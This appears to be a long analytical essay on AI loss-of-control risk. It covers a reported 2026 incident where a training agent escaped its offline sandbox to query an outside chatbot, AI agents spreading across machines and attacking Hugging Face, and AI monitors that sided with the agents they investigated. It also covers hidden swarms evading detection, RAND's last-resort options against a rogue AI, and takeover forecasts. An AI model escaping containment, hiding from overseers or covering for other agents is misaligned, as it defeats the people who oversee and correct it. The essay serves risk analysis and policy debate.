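On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached the internet and asked an outside chatbot for help with its task. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued until someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

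OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, and said the model involved would not resume training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would force companies to state their assumptions, but the September run already had a safety case, and one of its assumptions was wrong.

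*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI also built a central system for stopping research work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself goes down. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that the delay comes from how the system stores permissions between checks, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

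Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events over about two days in July's attack, or roughly six a minute. At that rate, a swarm would take about 900 actions if halting it took two and a half hours, but only three or four if it took 35 seconds. The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the run. If staff took the full 30 minutes to judge an alert, the swarm could take another 180 actions first. OpenAI now also stops work automatically if its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, which removes the human delay in that one case.

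The isolation is also temporary. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also covers the period after training. According to 日本時事新聞, employees start using a new model in their own work before the public gets it. The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and relies more on alignment and monitoring after it, although it says alignment alone cannot yet be trusted to prevent harm during research. A hidden deployment of the kind Cotra describes could well start at this stage, because the model would have legitimate access to much of what it needed.

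### How Hugging Face used AI to defend itself

Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that language models sorted through its security data and flagged the break-in. The company then used AI agents to go through the attackers' recorded actions and work out what had happened and which credentials were affected. It says this analysis took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The requests had to include large amounts of the attackers' material, and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* reports that the safeguards were OpenAI's, but Hugging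 Face did not name a provider.

GLM-5.2 is also the model that spread to all eight machines in most of Anthropic's worm trials in October, so the same freely available model can help a defender or power an attack. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, but does not argue against safeguards on commercial models.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, is more sceptical of AI defenders, citing METR's AI assistants, which sometimes sided with the agents they were investigating. One assistant failed to clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which referred to the unauthorised message board where the agents were planning the attack.

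The two experiences conflict less than they seem to, because Hugging Face mostly needed to know what had happened on its machines, whereas METR's assistants also had to judge whether the agents' conduct was acceptable. AI seems more reliable at establishing what happened than at judging whether it was acceptable. This is a concern for companies that rely on AI monitors, which have to decide whether an unusual action is a problem.

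Defenders also need to know whose agents they are fighting. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could stop them at their source, and neither company connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents for about a week. *Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. Colin Shea-Blymyer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Defense One that AI agents make this harder, because investigators often recognise attackers by their habits and many attackers may soon use the same agents. A government that mistook rogue AI agents for a foreign attack could waste time or retaliate against an innocent country.

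OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief "defender's window", in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. The company wants governments to give defenders advanced AI and fix old weaknesses before attackers catch up. But the most capable models are little use to defenders if they refuse to help during an attack.

### Last resorts against an AI spread across the world

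If early measures failed, governments would have few good options. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an AI that has spread worldwide, or is about to, and imminently threatens human well-being and the US government's survival. It examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

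One way to try to stop a misaligned AI would be to explode nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion could damage electronics on the ground, but only across about 100,000 square kilometres. Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering even a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a metal-clad building without windows can cut its strength tenfold, so data centres might survive while the electricity grid failed. People could lose their power, communications and computers, while the AI restored itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

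Another is to shut down the internet, which would stop the AI from spreading further or coordinating its copies. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and many industrial systems. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Governments could have the largest network operators stop directing traffic. Many of these operators are outside the United States, and almost all of them would have to act at once.
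- They could disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be more practical. But stored copies would keep much of the directory working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- They could physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 of these exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would find another route.

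Even successfully shutting down the internet would leave the AI running on the machines it had already reached. People would then have to find and remove it without the internet to coordinate their work.

The third response is to release other AI systems against the rogue AI. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", could copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools are relatively more likely to work than the other options, and a hunter could use whole data centres while its target had to take computing power wherever it could find it. But nobody has shown that these tools would work. Limits that kept a hunter under human control might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and without those limits it might become a second rogue AI. Digital vermin would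 also take over computers that people needed.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention. That conclusion depends partly on the paper's extreme scenario. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or separating networks, but says they would probably be critical to an overall strategy. They would be much more useful against an AI in a few known places, and today's frontier models need hardware found mainly in data centres. The paper therefore gives strong reasons to act before an AI spreads, but it does not rule out stopping one before then.

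### When an incident becomes an emergency

An early response requires someone to decide that an incident is serious enough to act on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies did not agree on the warning signs, and detection depended mostly on the developers, with little independent checking. The study warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

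The study appeared in July 2025, and events the following summer supported much of it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule now sets a threshold for its own staff, but not for government intervention. Somani and colleagues recommend that companies set clear rules for escalating problems to senior staff and practise using them. They want governments to consider mandatory incident reporting, protect employees who raise concerns and keep track of large computing resources. Faster reporting could have helped the Australian authorities in June, and a record of who runs large amounts of computing could help trace a swarm to its source.

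### What people still control

People have a large advantage over any AI system in a data centre because they keep the data centre running. It needs a constant supply of electricity and cooling, and its parts wear out. Replacement chips come from specialised factories that depend on suppliers in many countries. An AI that drove away the people who do this work would soon struggle to keep running, unless it had machines that could replace them. Vermeer assumes that the AI in his worst case can survive without human maintainers, but does not explain how it would reach that point. Robots have been slow to learn ordinary physical tasks, so doing without human maintainers looks a long way off compared with breaking into computers.

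This dependence gives an AI a reason not to attack the people who maintain it, but also a reason to stay hidden and useful until it no longer needs them. In Cotra's scenario, people keep supplying the swarm with power and chips because they don't know it is there. If they found out, they would still have to work out which machines it was using, and other people might need those machines.

Growing reliance on AI would also make people slower to switch it off. Suppose a suspected rogue deployment would cause $20 billion of damage if the suspicion were right, and shutting down the service for a week would prevent this at a cost of $1 billion. On expected cost alone, a shutdown is worthwhile if the suspicion has more than a 5% chance of being right. If hospitals, banks and power companies later come to rely on the service and the shutdown would cost $10 billion, the threshold rises to 50%. By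 then, the system might also be better at hiding the evidence officials would need to reach that level of confidence.

OpenAI lost 11 days of work on its most capable models during its September pause, but withdrawing a service that hospitals needed would hurt people who had no part in the decision. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy as agents become part of economic and technical systems. Alternative suppliers and staff who can still do the work by hand would make a shutdown cheaper. If they cut its cost from $10 billion to $2 billion, officials could justify acting on a 10% suspicion instead of waiting for 50%.

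## How likely it is within twenty years

The chance of an AI takeover by 2046 is the chance that AI systems become capable of one by then, multiplied by the chance that one happens if they do. Most arguments about timing concern only the first probability.

Suppose two people agree that there is a 20% chance of a takeover soon after capable systems arrive. One gives a 50% chance that such systems arrive within ten years and the other gives 10%, but both give an 80% chance that they arrive within twenty. They therefore disagree about the risk of a takeover over the next decade, which one puts at 10% and the other at 2%, but both put the risk over twenty years at 16%.

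### How fast AI is improving

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic had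 understated its earlier scores, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can check only part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

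The public version of the index also shows fast progress. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gap equals about four months of progress. However, a point near the top of the scale may not represent the same gain in ability as a point lower down, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how Epoch built the scale.

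Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers METR's result more important than the attack on Hugging Face. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour.

1. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
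2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress would then need four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra guesses that Anthropic now needs about ten times as much as it would without AI, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up its staff informally report.

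If better models then speed up research further, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls it naive, and the result is sensitive to the second step. If experiments mattered twice as much as labour, two to three times the progress would take 8 to 27 times the labour. In that case, either AI was already helping far more than staff reported, or something else explained part of the speed-up. Thorstad described the same bottleneck, and the redactions make it hard to judge from outside.

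Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said it had, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Faster progress does not mean that current models can cause a disaster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low.

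### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person five hours, although the model may need much less time.

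GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but Faisal puts the recent doubling time at 3.6 months.

A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, or 5.6 doublings. Starting from November 2026, models would reach it in mid-2028 if each doubling took 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if each took seven. That difference matters a great deal for testing Amodei's forecast for 2027, but hardly at all for a forecast about 2046.

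The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At 3.6 months per doubling, such an error would move the date at which models reach any given horizon by only about four months.

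A more serious problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth in time horizons look less impressive. The growth since then is harder to discount, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with length outside that range.

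### Why test results may not carry over

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that software can check. Developers can train models heavily on such work because a computer can reward each correct answer. Training a model to choose a good research question is harder because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

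In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design a new test of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them led Epoch's index.

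The largest reported gap comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. Naam converted scores on the Epoch index into METR-style horizons, meaning the length of task that a model finishes 80% of the time. These horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimated horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the real horizon of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's figure.

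Critics suggested that impossible tasks might distort the comparison, or that Anthropic, which has not published similar data, might be far ahead. Naam also compares the companies' figures with an extrapolation, since METR had not measured those horizons directly. If the real horizon is 12 minutes, it would have to double 7.6 times to reach a 40-hour week, which is 200 times as long. If it doubled only once a year, models would get there in about 2034. They would fail to reach it by 2046 only if each doubling took longer than about two and a half years. Naam's data are strong evidence against a takeover in 2027, but much weaker evidence against one within twenty years.

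A hostile network also differs from an office because mistakes on the network can be impossible to undo. METR's original study found that models did worse on tasks with irreversible mistakes, limited chances to try again or unclear signs of success, although they were improving at a similar rate on these tasks. Suppose a hidden swarm has a 90% chance of getting through any given week unnoticed. Its chance of lasting six months is 0.9²⁶, or about 6%. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a weekly chance of about 97%. A model that succeeds half the time on week-long tasks may be very useful to a company but still be unlikely to stay hidden for months.

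AI seems better suited to breaking into systems than to staying hidden in them. An agent can quickly tell whether it has gained access, much as it can tell whether a program runs, and a swarm of agents can fail at many companies and still succeed at a few. But an agent trying to hide often can't tell whether anyone has noticed it. Benchmarks may therefore be a better guide to when costly cyber incidents become possible than to when AI could hold on to power.

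### Forecasts of general AI

In October, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. A month later, Digg reported that his co-founder Shane Legg had put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Minimal AGI is a lower bar, which Legg defines as an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Since about 2011, he has named 2028 as the year by which the chance reaches 50%, so he was not simply reacting to recent progress.

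The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In their scenario, a fictional company automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, misaligned AI later kills almost everyone. When they wrote it, the authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for these advances, but some gave better than even odds that the advances would take longer.

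They have since moved their dates in both directions. In late 2025 Kokotajlo gave a date of "around 2030", because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. By November 2026 he again put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that METR's findings at Anthropic show that events are several months ahead of the scenario. These shifts of a year or two each way suggest that the exact year was never well supported, although it is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes.

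These forecasts depend partly on the benchmarks, so a misleading benchmark would make the forecasts built on it misleading too. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI 2027 team calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

People who worry about AI have also underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast looked much too conservative. By November, the best models had reached roughly 40 hours. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

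A broader group of experts was less sure about the near term. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy experts and others over three years. In its first rounds, the experts gave roughly a one-in-four chance to a rapid scenario in which AI outperforms people at much difficult intellectual work by 2030. The median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of electricity or the car. These answers predate the summer of 2026, but the panel keeps questioning the same people, so its results will eventually show whose forecasts were accurate.

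The evidence makes it likely that AI systems will have most of the intellectual abilities needed for a takeover well before 2046. Someone who disagrees has to expect progress to slow down a lot and stay slow. AI systems may take much longer to become able to act in the physical world without human help.

### What surveys say about the danger

Etzioni's 2016 survey asked experts only about dates. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and asked about danger as well as dates. About 15% of those it contacted replied.

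The researchers asked when machines working without help would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When the question was when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The wording alone changed the answer by 69 years, so it is hard to treat 2047 as a considered forecast.

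The risk questions had a similar problem. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another version asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI. That should be less likely, because it leaves out other causes, but the median answer was 10%. Averages were higher than medians on both questions because some respondents gave very high figures. If nine people say 1% and one says 80%, the median is 1% but the average is 8.9%.

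Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to get more considered answers with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In this study, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk. For each risk they knew about, each expert estimated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

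They did this for two scenarios, one in which companies and governments carried on as they were and one in which both took practical, cost-effective precautions. For misaligned AI, the average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 9% with precautions. This was a reported 8 percentage points lower than without them, so the figure without precautions was about 17%.

Those numbers are high compared with most estimates of takeover, but "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The botnet Amodei describes could reach that level without killing anyone or giving AI lasting power. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments whose estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%, but much of the difference could come from the tournaments' threshold of 800 million deaths.

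Some of it probably also comes from who answered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Still, the study suggests that many informed people take seriously the possibility of a very costly accident involving misaligned AI within five years. They gave their answers before the incidents of 2026.

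### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a more explicit estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand their situation well, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research and persuasion. He divided the path to disaster into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

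| Step, by 2070 | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
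| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Evidence about the pace of AI bears most directly on the first step. Raising that estimate from 65% to 95%, as someone might after the progress of 2026, changes the final figure only from about 5% to 7.5%. The third and fifth steps concern how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could stop it. Also doubling Carlsmith's estimates for those two steps, from 40% to 80%, would bring the final figure to 30%.

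Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10% by 2022. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one step other than the first, which concerns timing, because even certainty about that step would give only 7.9%.

The probabilities in the table also depend heavily on which event is being estimated. Carlsmith's original numbers give about a 14% chance of more than $1 trillion of damage, nearly three times the chance of permanent catastrophe. With the first step at 95%, the chance of that much damage rises to about 20%. People would eventually recover in many of those cases, which Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control.

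People hesitate to give any single step a probability near 100%, so when the probabilities are multiplied, dividing a story into more steps tends to make it look less likely. The steps may also leave out other routes to disaster. But the estimate can be too high, since a vivid story can make each step seem likelier than it is. This method is more useful for finding out where two people disagree than for deciding whether the probability is 5% or 10%.

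### Why horizons mislead

Comparing forecasts with different end dates requires some arithmetic. If the risk is the same every year and adds up to 10% over ten years, as in the lowest reading of Hubinger's estimate, the yearly risk *r* satisfies

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9

which makes *r* about 1.05%. The chance of getting through twenty years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the risk over that time is 19%. Spreading Carlsmith's original 5% evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070 gives only about 2% in any twenty-year period. The gap between Carlsmith's original estimate and Hubinger's is therefore wider than "5%" and "10%" make it sound.

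But a constant rate is unlikely, since the risk should jump once systems are capable enough. It could fall again if people learned to control the systems, or if they turned out to be safe.

Christiano puts the risk at roughly 10% over the next year. At a constant rate, that would become 88% over twenty years (1 − 0.9²⁰), but he puts the chance of eventual disaster at about 50%, even with development at full speed. The two estimates are compatible if much of his uncertainty is about whether the yearly risk is high or low.

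Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems are safe, and a 20% chance of takeover each year if they are not. The risk in the first year is then 10%. Ten years without a takeover would be strong evidence that the systems are safe, so the risk in the eleventh year would be only about 2%. The total risk over twenty years is 49%. These numbers are made up and may not match Christiano's reasoning, but they show how the risk can be high next year and much lower later. The calculation also assumes that the systems are not hiding their aims.

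### What experts' disagreement means

In a project by the Forecasting Research Institute, people worried about AI and sceptics spent weeks discussing each other's arguments, but this barely narrowed the gap between their forecasts. The median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median sceptic gave about 0.1%.

When thoughtful people still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred after exchanging their best arguments, the available evidence isn't enough to settle the matter. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain of disaster or safety. But it doesn't mean that the risk is 50%, or that the truth lies halfway between the two groups. Agreement wouldn't have proved much either, because experts' views are not independent and there are no past takeovers to check them against. Saeri and colleagues similarly note that estimates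 about misalignment are hard to calibrate because there is no historical rate.

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The worried group's median was about 40% and the sceptics' about 30%. Many of the sceptics seem to have thought that advanced AI was dangerous, but that the danger would take much longer to arrive.

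## Whether to act now when the date is disputed

How much a disagreement about dates matters for policy depends on how long it takes to prepare.

### The argument from lead time

Stuart Russell expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years but was worried anyway. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he explains why by imagining that a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply. Russell thinks people have responded to AI in much the same way.

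The comparison assumes that dangerous AI will arrive, which some sceptics dispute, but the argument also works with probabilities. Suppose someone gives dangerous AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2037, 30% by 2047 and 50% by 2060. If preparation takes ten years, starting now leaves a 15% chance of being caught unprepared, and starting in ten years doubles it to 30%. The median date of 2060 doesn't affect this calculation. If preparation took only one year, waiting for clearer signs would be much safer.

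Some preparation, such as passing laws, takes years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The law entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the Commission could not fine the companies that make those models until August 2026. A law proposed today that took as long would not take full effect until 2032, just after the end of the near-term period.

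### The risk of acting too early

The same law also illustrates the argument for waiting. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed and included almost nothing about general-purpose models, so legislators had to add rules for them later. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the general dilemma in 1980. People can easily change a technology when it is new, but by the time they know what harm it does, changing it has become expensive.

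Amodei makes a similar argument about slowing AI down, which he thinks made little sense when people proposed it in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

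The argument for waiting is convincing for alignment experiments, since Anthropic's early chat training did little to prepare models to act as agents. It is less convincing for other preparation, because governments can set up a reporting system, train inspectors or pay for manual backups at a waterworks before dangerous models exist. A three-year head start on reporting would have been useful in the summer of 2026.

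People who wait also have to recognise when to stop waiting. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms while alignment research continued. It argued that there was plenty of time because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Sixteen months later, METR concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. By then the assumption behind the advice had failed, and a major law usually takes longer than sixteen months to pass.

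### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Brookings was partly concerned about limited resources. Other critics argue that talk of catastrophe itself does harm by drawing attention away from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. The best-known statement of this view is a 2023 editorial in *Nature* titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. But the committee did not rule out catastrophe, and it noted that there were no early-warning indicators.

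This complaint has continued despite the incidents of 2026. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University said in September that existential risk gets media hype "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening" (ABC11, *What are the top threats posed by AI*, 2026). He was more worried about people using AI to make weapons.

The philosopher Huw Price replies in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. He thinks even an unlikely danger deserves attention if the possible harm is large enough. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions critics' claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made more people worry.

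Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Of the participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause. The later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

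The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

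One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests would produce three or four false positives on average at that threshold even if no effect were real. The third and largest study found no such drop.

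These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and the surveys predate the summer of 2026. The rating scales also let people worry more about everything at once, whereas a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Alarming claims about AI could therefore still distract institutions from present harms, even if they don't distract the public.

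### Problems with "near-term" and "long-term"

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that AI's immediate and long-term problems are connected, and that dividing researchers into rival camps makes both harder to solve. Choices about how to oversee today's systems affect what people can do about later ones.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a 2020 paper by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, argues that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they would be. In 2023 people commonly assumed that near-term risks were well understood and fairly mild, while extreme risks were speculative and far away. Christiano's forecast of a possible takeover within a year is near, speculative and extreme, so it fits neither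 label.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one builds through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, weak security and loss of trust, until society can no longer withstand a shock it would once have survived. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that the harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse.

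If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms also helps to prevent catastrophe. Poorly defended hospitals are a problem now and would be a bigger one during an attack by a swarm. But the accumulative argument is hard to test, since someone could describe almost any social harm as a small step towards collapse. It is more useful when its proponents identify a particular weakness and explain how it would make recovery harder.

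### Measures that make sense on any timeline

Securing infrastructure is the easiest measure to justify while the date is disputed. Criminals and hostile governments already attack hospitals, pipelines and power grids, so better security and manual backups are worth having even if no AI system ever acts against people's wishes. The main obstacle is money, especially for small utilities and public services.

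Incident reporting takes fewer resources and also makes sense whichever timeline is right. People on all sides are arguing from a short list of events, several of which became known only because outsiders noticed them. More complete records would help show whether agents' behaviour was getting worse.

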